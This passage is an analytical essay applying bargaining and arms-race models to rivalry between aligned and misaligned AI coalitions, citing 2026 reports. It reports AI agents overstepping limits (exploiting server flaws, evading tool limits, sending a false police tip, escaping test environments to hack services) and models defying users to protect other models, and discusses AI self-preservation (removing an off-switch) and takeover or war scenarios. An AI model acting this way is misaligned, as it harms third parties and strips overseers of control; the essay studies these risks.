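Those were exercises in hacking, run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. IANS reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Some of the websites belonged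 to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, Claude could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

None of this is evidence of a plan to gain bargaining power. A system with such a plan would seek assets that outlast its current task and would probably hide them until it was ready to negotiate. Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number it needed for the exercise. Across the four security incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

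In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess is also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, the lack of evidence of a hidden plan will become less reassuring as models become more capable, because a system that is better at hiding a plan would leave the same clean record as one that has none.

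Anthropic describes simulations in which models acted on motives of their own, defying a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human colleague. These cases are closer to a misaligned side's behaviour than a workaround on a website is, but the researchers designed the simulations to look for such behaviour. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and by how deceptive it was. A system that was secretly building up its bargaining power would probably score high on both.

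Overreach by agents trying to complete a task could matter in a build-up even if no system plans a resource grab. Suppose an aligned coalition tells its agents to acquire as much computing hardware as the law allows before a merger. Agents that work around obstacles as Claude did might break the law or seize a rival's equipment solely to complete the assignment. The rival could not easily tell whether the coalition had ordered it.

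## Effects on safety work and the speed of deployment

An aligned side that tests its AI systems before relying on them gets less power from the same resources than a rival that skips the tests. If each side's weight in the merger depends on its power, testing reduces the aligned side's influence over the successor, which gives it a reason to test less. Economists have modelled the same incentive among companies racing to build advanced AI. These companies compete for a market and do not expect to merge their goals with a rival's, so applying the results to merging AI systems is an inference.

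### What precautions cost

The basic model of build-up gives a rough idea of how strong the temptation could be. In an illustrative case, a stake of 100 is divided strictly by power (w = 1). Because of its precautions, the aligned side uses 1.5 units of resources for each unit of power, while its rival uses 1. In equilibrium, each side uses 24 units of resources, which gives the aligned side 16 units of power and its rival 24. The aligned side gets 40 of the stake and nets 16, while its rival gets 60 and nets 36. If the aligned side drops its precautions, the two sides are equal again and each nets 25.

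Dropping safety work raises the aligned side's share from 16 to 25, but it may also add some chance of losing everything, for example because an untested system turns against the people who built it. If that chance is q, the aligned side's expected share is 25 × (1 − q), which is more than 16 as long as q is below 36 percent. A side that cared only about its expected share would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of losing everything to avoid falling behind.

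The aligned side is less tempted to drop precautions when the division rule depends less on power. At w = 0.5, it nets 33 with precautions and 37.5 without, so it gains from dropping them only if the added risk is below 12 percent. At w = 0, it gets 50 either way and gains nothing by dropping them. These limits assume that both sides know about the risk and reduce their build-up to match. Under that assumption, the limits are the same whether the disaster would ruin both sides or leave everything to the rival.

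Coalitions may drop even precautions that take few resources. Under a strict split by power, a precaution that adds 10 percent to the resources needed to gain power is worth keeping only if it prevents at least a 9 percent chance of losing everything. A precaution that doubles the resources needed must prevent at least a 56 percent chance.

An aligned side would probably be more careful than this, because it cares about people as well as its share. If it counts the deaths in a disaster as a further loss of 50, the highest risk it would accept falls from 36 percent to 12 percent. That is still far more than a side without a rival would accept to save the same money.

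Precautions reduce a side's net gain this much only because its rival doesn't take them. If both sides had to spend 1.5 per unit of power, each would still spend 25 and net 25, but would end up with a third less power. If only one side then dropped its precautions, it would net 36. A misaligned side also has to check its own successors, so the real difference in spending per unit could be smaller than in the example.

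Some safety work is useful only after the merger, and splitting the successor's influence discourages that work too. Suppose a research project takes 5 units of resources and would make the successor worth 8 units more, whichever side's goals it serves. A side without a rival would do the project, but one that expects half of the successor's influence would gain only 4 units, so it would leave the project to its rival, which has the same reason not to do it.

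### Racing to deploy first

Formal models of racing and AI safety go back to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who argued that intense competition leads developers to give up safety for speed. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system. Deploying it costs I. The system is aligned with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is aligned, it is worth V, and the second developer gets a share S while the one that deployed first gets the rest. If it is misaligned, both developers lose D.

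Going first is then worth

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and going second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it has no effect on the comparison. A developer prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, each developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the second developer to deploy gets nothing. Each would rather go first once the system is worth 12.5. But a developer without a rival would wait until it was worth 62.5, because the expected benefits wouldn't cover the expected losses below that value. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because both developers race to deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off. If each developer would lose 400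 in a catastrophe, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5.

The main question is whether the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model covers the time before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each developer can assume its rival will accelerate. The suicide region is therefore stronger evidence that races are hard to stop than that rivals must start one.

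In Tan's model, neither developer has any reason to go first if the second gets half the prize. In the example, a 44 percent share would be enough to close the suicide region, and the required share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment to share the profits from advanced AI once someone has built it.

A merger between an aligned and a misaligned side complicates this result because a catastrophe may not harm both sides. If an aligned coalition's untested system turns against people, a paperclip maximiser may lose little and could end up with everything. Tan finds that a loss discourages early deployment when it falls only on the developer that deploys, and proposes creating such a loss by requiring developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system. An aligned side would already face such a loss, so it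 may have more reason for caution than a company in Tan's race.

The other feature has the opposite effect. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of alignment. If a developer in the example gives its own system an 80 percent chance and its rival's 70 percent, the premium is 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the system were worth nothing. Tan calculates the premium for a winner-takes-all race, but by the same formulas it also applies under an equal split. An aligned side is especially likely to reason this way, because it has good grounds to think that its rival's systems are dangerous to people.

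### How much of the risk comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a race would shorten the most dangerous period of AI development. The model follows three companies from the first AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. The risk of catastrophe rises with the systems' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as researchers learn more about safety. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but also means more months with systems that are already dangerous.

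When the companies race, they take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and made the contest just strong enough for them to choose this. The model further assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that safety research always gets 5 percent of it, and that the prize for leading the market is half of what the three companies stand to gain. The model therefore cannot show that companies race, only how much a common rule might change if they do.

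Two forces make the companies go faster than they would under the common rule. The contest rewards whoever arrives early, and each company counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would also ruin the other two. Gan calls the second force the hazard externality. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's research share into the model's formula for arrival dates.

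| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the added risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between the race and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The results differ so much because the two forces multiply each other, so a company that ignores two thirds of the damage it may do needs only a third as much reason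 to speed up.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in the race. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the added risk if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. So the contest is the larger cause if racing is extremely dangerous, but probably not if the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent.

No contest of this kind would lead the companies to spend half of their computing power on capability research if the risk in a race is below about 12 percent or if the period would last less than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they don't assume a race at full speed, but someone who accepts them might find that the model doesn't fit at all.

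The number of rivals also matters. With two racing companies instead of three, the period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. The two-company case is closer to a merger between two coalitions, although both of Gan's companies would lose everything in a catastrophe and a misaligned coalition might not.

### Why a guaranteed share may not slow the race

The incentive to race depends on how much a side gains by getting ahead, not on how much the loser keeps. Tan's result therefore only seems to conflict with the basic model. In Tan's model, giving the loser a share of the prize makes the race less intense. In the basic model, a merger also gives each side a share, yet two sides that expect to merge build up heavily because each can still gain by getting ahead.

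In Tan's model, getting ahead raises a developer's share from the loser's share, S, to 1 − S. The gain, 1 − 2S, corresponds to the power weight, w. If the loser gets 10 percent, w is 0.8, and if it gets half, w is 0.

Gan's three companies also have a power weight, w. Half of the possible gain is the prize for leading the market, and the companies split the other half equally if no catastrophe happens. So w is 0.5, with early arrival in place of power. The companies race even though each is sure of a sixth of the total if all three survive. When Gan cuts the prize to a quarter of the total, the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Raising the prize to three quarters increases the risk to 81 percent.

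The next table applies different rules to the safety example, assuming that a fight would destroy none of the stake. A decisiveness of 1.5 means that a 60–40 lead in power gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

| How the sides divide the stake | Least the weaker side can get | Largest added risk the aligned side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, decisiveness 1.5 | 0 | 92% |
| Winner takes all, decisiveness 1 | 0 | 36% |
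| Merger, shares strictly by power (w = 1) | Its share of total power | 36% |
| Merger, half weight on power (w = 0.5) | 25 | 12% |
| Merger, fixed equal shares (w = 0) | 50 | None |

A merger that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning therefore does not improve safety in this model. A risk-neutral side values a certain 40 percent of the stake as much as a 40 percent chance of all of it, so it has the same reason to drop its precautions. A guaranteed share helps if the sides dislike gambling, or if their shares rise more slowly than their chances of winning. The second condition matters most when a small lead would decide a war. If the sides expected such a war but agreed to split the stake in proportion to their resources, the limit in the example would fall from 92 to 36 percent.

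Fixed shares can remove the motive to rush deployment even if they are unequal. In Tan's model only an equal split works, because the larger share goes to whoever deploys first. But if two coalitions agreed that the aligned side would get 70 percent and the misaligned side 30 percent whatever happens, neither could raise its share by rushing.

Other reasons to hurry would remain even if shares were fixed, including Tan's saviour premium. With no contest, Gan's companies still run a 12 percent risk, twice the risk under the common rule, because each ignores the harm it may do to the others.

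Sharing research is another way to stop either side from getting ahead. In Gan's model of ideal open source, every company publishes its findings immediately, and the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule. One company's progress helps all of them equally, so none can win by speeding up. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private. Two coalitions would also have to stop competing over chips and weapons, which they can't share by publishing.

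A known merger date could encourage each side to deploy systems before they are safe. Power that a side acquires after the date adds nothing to its merger weight, so each side would want its newest systems deployed before then, whether or not it had finished testing them. Tan describes a similar danger in monitoring. Reliable inspections calm a race while both developers are far from the goal, but a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. After the merger, the successor would have no rival and could take its time over safety, so a merger might shorten the dangerous period but make its last months more dangerous.

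### The White House Accord

The models suggest that competing companies might agree on safety measures more easily than on speed, and the main agreement of 2026 fits this pattern. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks each company to set up:

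1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

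It sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI. Gan concludes that, in the model, it would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change that.

The accord could still make a race safer. Gan calculates that if every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 percent, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by using all their remaining computing power for capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. The accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so the 54 percent is an illustration, not a forecast of its effect.

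Common standards also make caution less of a disadvantage. In the safety example, precautions leave a side no worse off overall if its rival takes them too. A company may find it easier to justify testing its models thoroughly if the five other signatories have promised to do the same. But a company that quietly did less would gain an advantage, so the effect depends on auditors noticing. Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

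All six signatories are American, so the accord also does nothing to reassure them about Chinese competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that trying to beat China to human-level AI could start a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States might provoke the competition it fears. They argue from past arms races and present policy, and do not measure how much safety work competition has displaced.

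### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. After that, smaller reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding success, continued, but OpenAI's largest planned ones stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

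The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed this was impossible. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

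Tan predicts that limited disasters will not deter developers from accelerating, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of that prediction. OpenAI is a leading developer, and it stopped work on its best models though no law required it to, without waiting for its rivals to stop.

However, an 11-day pause is a weak test of whether developers would give up speed when it matters. Under Gan's formulas, if one of three equal companies arrived 11 days late, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 32.7 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by about 1 percent, so the pause would be worthwhile if it removed even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore pause for a week or two after a serious incident and still behave as Gan's model predicts. The common rule, by contrast, would delay the same companies by more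 than four years.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to catastrophe. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, but the president said that because the United States was leading China, it would not be "putting on brakes."

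Basu mentions a New York Times report that staff warned OpenAI's executives about safety months before the first hacking incidents, and that the executives dismissed the warnings. The race models predict this kind of behaviour, although competition may not have been the reason for it.

OpenAI itself seems to regard stopping alone as a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a coordinated pause with rival companies at a staff meeting shortly before the September incident. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an AI-assisted summary of that post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026),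 the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and warned that a developer holding back alone can fall behind.

Gan's figures support the case for acting together, but they also suggest that one company's restraint would reduce the risk. If one of three companies slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the others would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. OpenAI's proposal would have developers prove that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but it does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

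## How a build-up can end in attack

A build-up can also start a war before the two sides can merge. If the aligned side expects its rival to be much stronger next year, it may do better to attack this year. Political scientists developed the theory of such wars for states and have compared it with historical cases. No AI coalition has fought one, so applying the theory to AI is an inference.

### Why a better deal may not prevent war

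Fearon asked why wars keep happening when some peaceful deal should be better for both sides, and found two explanations that don't require anyone to be irrational. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or a side may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

A secret build-up creates the information problem by hiding one side's strength from the other. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that a split in proportion to strength is self-enforcing if both sides know the balance of power and neither can gain by striking first. But if each side knows only its own strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will settle only for a large share, and a weak side would pretend to be strong to get the same if doing so carried no risk of war.

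More information does not always make war less likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him, so it became more willing to fight.

Powell traces many wars to the commitment problem, including some that seem to have another cause. For example, Tomasik's risk-seeking agent would reject an equal split and gamble on a war. It should prefer a lottery with the same odds, since a lottery destroys nothing. But the loser can still go to war, just as many losers in the coin-flip experiment still fought for the prize.

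### When one side is about to fall behind

Suppose the stake is 100 and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. The aligned side has a 60 percent chance of winning today, but its rival is building data centres that will raise the rival's chance from 40 to 80 percent. If the aligned side attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of the remaining 80, or 48. Once the data centres are running, the rival could expect 64 from a war and would accept no less in a peaceful deal, which would leave the aligned side with at most 36. The aligned side therefore does better to attack now.

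Both sides would prefer a deal to war. War is worth 48 to the aligned side and 32 to its rival, so a split of 58 to 42 would leave each of them 10 better off. The rival would promise the aligned side 58 today, but it could demand at least 64 for itself once the data centres are finished. The aligned side knows this, so it has little reason to trust the promise unless something binds the rival to it.

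Powell's general condition compares the growth in what the rising side could secure by fighting with the amount that peace saves. Let Δ be the rise in that side's chance of winning from one period to the next, and f the fraction of the stake that would survive a war. Two sides that care enough about the future will fight if

Δ · f > 1 − f

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. The aligned side would attack unless war destroyed more than about 29 percent of the stake. If war would destroy at least half the stake, the rising side can always offer enough to prevent an attack, however fast it is growing.

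The rising side can also try to delay an attack by handing over income until its power has grown. In Powell's model, the stake yields income in every period, and the rising side can offer at most all of it. Suppose the stake yields 100 per period. If each side values next period's income at 80 percent of this period's, war is worth 240 to the aligned side and waiting is worth up to 244, so it waits. At 90 percent, war is worth 480 and waiting at most 424, so it attacks. Present income is therefore less likely to keep a coalition from attacking if that coalition plans for the distant future.

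Slower growth by the rival can prevent the attack. If the rival's chance of winning rose in two steps of 20 percentage points, one period apart, waiting would be worth up to 482 at the 90 percent rate, which is just enough. The more the sides care about the future, the slower the growth has to be.

All these figures assume that the declining side eventually gets the best deal its rival would accept. The usual rules for dividing a merger give that side less. The next table applies them to the same example, assuming that the merger happens after the data centres are finished and that neither side gets any income before then.

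| How the later merger divides the stake | Aligned side's share if war would destroy 20% | Destruction needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rival gets the least it would accept | 36 | 29% |
| Equal gains over war | 26 | 44% |
| Strict split by power | 20 | 67% |

Dividing influence strictly by power therefore rewards a build-up and gives the side that is falling behind a stronger reason to attack. Its rival could offer better terms to prevent an attack, but could not credibly promise more than 36.

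Merging immediately would solve the problem. Today, both sides would prefer a merger to a war if the aligned side's share were between 48 and 68, and nobody could reopen the bargain after the merger. The danger arises when one side's power grows quickly before merging is possible.

### First strikes and concessions

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish a preventive war, which a side starts because it expects to weaken over the long term, from a preemptive war, which it starts because it fears an immediate attack. Powell shows that both follow the same logic. Suppose that two sides are equally strong, that whichever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and that war would destroy 20 percent of a stake of 100. Striking first is worth 52 to each side, so no split of the 100 can give both that much. A side that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden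 shift in power.

AI coalitions might face this problem if they attack through undisclosed software flaws, which become useless once the rival finds and fixes them. But making attack easier does not always make rivals worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst somewhere between that point and the largest advantage for attackers.

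Concessions can shift power too. If the aligned side gives its rival some data centres to keep the peace, the rival becomes stronger and can ask for more. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders, only for them to come back. According to Powell, Fearon showed in 1996 that the sides can still avoid war through a series of concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly.

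The danger comes from a concession that makes power jump, such as handing over a mountain pass. How large the jump must be to cause war depends on which side makes the offers. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 20 percent of the stake and the conceding side makes the offers, war follows only if the jump is larger than 25 percentage points. If the side that gains from the concession makes the offers, a jump of any size can be enough.

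### How deterrence makes peace less valuable

War can also become attractive without any shift in power, because keeping the peace through arms uses up resources. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, can win territory, and bring better terms in other disputes. Both states would gain by arming less, but under a "war constraint" they can limit their arms only to the point where neither would prefer to attack.

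Spending on arms can make an attack more attractive by lowering the value of peace. In a made-up example, two very patient sides each receive 50 a year. The winner of a war would receive 80 a year and no longer need arms, while the loser would receive nothing. If each side spends 5 a year on arms, peace is worth 45 a year, so an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 56 percent. If each spends 15, peace is worth 35 a year, and the threshold falls to 44 percent.

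A side that arms more to deter its rival therefore becomes easier to tempt into war itself. The rival must then arm more to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. This leaves the two sides less room to agree on limits. In the usual account of the security dilemma, arms races arise because states that are content with what they have can't tell whether others are. Fearon's feedback loop can occur even without that uncertainty.

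Powell reaches a similar result even when attacking first brings no advantage. If two patient sides together spend more on deterrence than war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war. In the example, war would destroy 20 a year, so two equal sides would rather fight once each spends more than 10 a year.

President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of keeping ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The letter is good evidence that a leader can reason this way. But the United States did not attack, even though its advantage was shrinking, and deterrence lasted for decades.

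### Paying for peace every period or for war once

Skaperdas works out when the cost of staying armed leads to war. In this repeated version of the arming model, the two sides choose their arms in each period and then either split that period's income peacefully or fight. Peace leaves both sides in place, so they have to arm again in the next period. War permanently destroys part of the income, but the winner keeps the rest forever and never has to arm again. The two sides fight if

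δ / (1 − δ) > 2(1 − f) / f

where δ is again the discount factor. If 80 percent of the income would survive a war, they fight when δ is above 0.33. If half would survive, they fight when δ is above 0.67, and if only a tenth would survive, when δ is above 0.95.

In this model, caring more about the future makes war more likely. It makes permanent victory more valuable, and it also leads both sides to arm more heavily in every period of peace, because each side's bargaining position depends on what it could win in a war. McBride and Skaperdas found the same pattern in their experiment with students.

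A permanent merger ends the repeated spending on arms. Suppose the combined resources yield 100 per period, half would survive a war, and δ is 0.7. Each side then spends about 42 on arms per period. After this period's arms spending, permanent armed peace is worth 69 to each side, war is worth 83, and an immediate merger is worth 167. Unlike armed peace, the merger is better than war however much the sides care about the future, because it gives each of them half of the undamaged income forever.

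If the two sides can't merge yet, they have to keep spending resources on arms until they can. In the same example, if the merger is five periods away, waiting is worth 86 to each side and they keep the peace. If it is six periods away, waiting is worth 81 and they fight at once. At a δ of 0.9, they would wait at most two periods. The prospect of a merger therefore prevents war only if the merger is close enough. Coalitions that care most about the distant future may tolerate the least delay.

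These waiting times are probably too short, because Skaperdas assumes that the sides use up all their arms in each period. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, instead lets arms accumulate. In one possible outcome, two equal states build up until another period of building would not give either a large enough advantage to make attacking worthwhile. Computing hardware and most weapons also last several years. Once two coalitions reached that level, they would pay only for maintenance and replacements, so they could wait longer. They would still be exposed to a sudden shift in power while they waited.

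### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied the bargaining model of war to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper published in July 2025. The paper considers AI systems with roughly human-level power that can reason about strategy and whose goals conflict with people's. It leaves out systems so powerful that they would not need to bargain, much as people do not bargain with ants. Such systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources.

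Goldstein gives three reasons to expect fast shifts in power:

1. Scaling laws describe how AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, so companies have a financial reason to keep investing in larger ones.
2. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. A 2022 study by Wei and colleagues found tasks that smaller models could not do at all and larger ones could.
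3. Recursive self-improvement would occur if AI systems improved AI systems, so that each advance sped up the next.

Goldstein considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts, citing Fearon's result that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual ones. Goldstein also notes elsewhere in the paper that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory, so a jump on a test is not necessarily a jump in the chance of winning a war. If war would destroy 20 percent of the stake, Powell's condition requires the chance of victory to rise by more than 25 percentage points between one bargain and the next. Self-improvement seems the most likely of the three to cause such a rise, because it could affect many abilities at once and leave the other side little time to respond.

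The aligned and misaligned sides might also disagree about the rules for growth. An AI system would want to improve itself and remove its off-switch, and people would want to prevent both. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited amount would shift some power. That seems too pessimistic, because by Fearon's argument a limited shift need not lead to war if each step is small.

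Information would also be a problem. Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them, because nobody has fought one, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and AI abilities are hard to measure. METR and Anthropic disagreed over a capability threshold even though they were cooperating, which supports the last reason. Goldstein also expects many people to see no reason to bargain with an AI, because they will assume it could never be more than a docile tool.

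Goldstein's third cause of war is a lack of focal points, the obvious stopping places that let enemies limit a war without negotiating. Human armies have often spared cities or stopped at a coastline because each side could expect the other to do the same. An AI coalition may have no civilians or cities of its own for an enemy to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so a war would be more likely to become total. If both sides foresee this, they have less reason to start a war, so the lack of focal points may make war less likely but more destructive if it happens.

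The paper proposes a remedy for each cause:

- **Information:** Developers could measure militarily relevant abilities better, study how models reach their decisions, and run war games.
- **Shifts in power:** Governments could cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement.
- **Focal points:** People could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster they would destroy in return.

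Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems own property and trade, so that they have more to lose from war, and including them in democratic institutions. The cap on growth addresses Powell's problem most directly, but somebody has to enforce it on a side that would gain by breaking it. A separate AI territory could make a war easier to limit, but it would also give a misaligned side a protected place to build up. Including AI systems in a democracy comes closest to a merger, since a single government would serve both groups. Influence would then depend on votes, so an AI system that could copy itself easily might build up by adding voters.

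Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, the three philosophers defend several challenges to the hope of aligning AI, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's. Fearon's puzzle shows that conflicting goals are not enough to predict a war. The case for expecting war depends on whether the two sides could trust each other's information and promises.

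### Whether war would be too destructive to choose

The losses from fighting may be the best reason to doubt that a build-up would end in attack. Skaperdas thinks the severe losses a nuclear war would bring have helped to prevent one. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that fear of a rival's growth rarely causes a war by itself. Some cases come close to being exceptions, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Goldstein mentions. But that was a single air strike against a weaker opponent, not a war for everything both sides had.

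How much each side would lose in a war between AI coalitions depends on what it values. A war on Earth could kill billions of people and still leave almost all the matter and energy in other star systems untouched. A paperclip maximiser might count that as a 1 percent loss, while the aligned side might count it as a disaster.

Suppose a misaligned side and an aligned side are competing for a stake worth 100. A war would reduce the misaligned side's payoff by 1 and the aligned side's by 45. The misaligned side's chance of winning is 60 percent now but will fall to 20 percent as the aligned side grows. Attacking now is worth 60 − 1, or 59, to the misaligned side. Once the aligned side has grown, it could expect only 80 − 45, or 35, from a war, so it might concede as much as 65 to avoid one. In that case, the misaligned side has no need to attack. If a war would reduce the aligned side's payoff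 by only 10, the aligned side would concede at most 30, and the misaligned side would do better to attack now.

With fixed losses like these, Powell's condition becomes a comparison between the shift in power and the two sides' combined losses. Even if only one side dreads the war, its losses can prevent an attack by the other. But the side that dreads war may have to give up much of its share to keep the peace, and if it hides how much it dreads war to bargain better, it could provoke the attack it fears.

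### Sides that are not unified

Fearon and Skaperdas treat each side as a single decision-maker, as does Powell in most examples. But Powell also shows how rivalry within a coalition can lead to a war that neither coalition would choose as a whole.

Suppose the leaders of the aligned coalition get 80 percent of what it owns while they are in charge, but only 20 percent if others replace them. They expect a 50 percent chance of keeping control in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. The coalition has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 percent of a stake of 100. For the leaders, war is worth about 35.5 and a peace deal is worth half of the coalition's share, so they would reject any share below 71. The rival can expect 32 from war, so it would concede no more than 68. The leaders choose war, although the coalition as a whole would be better off with any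 share above 48 than with war.

Misaligned AI systems might be unable to fight an organised war if they are divided. Goldstein suggests keeping them divided by building AI systems with a wide range of designs and giving each a strong national loyalty. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. But Goldstein also argues that AI systems wouldn't need a government to go to war. They could fight as guerrillas in a civil war, or start with strikes against the companies that use them and gradually build up common funds and defences.

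Division also makes a merger harder, because no representative can hand over the resources of AI systems that don't take its orders. If some of those systems stayed outside the merger and kept building up, the successor would face a new rival and have to arm again.

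## Agreeing on shares early

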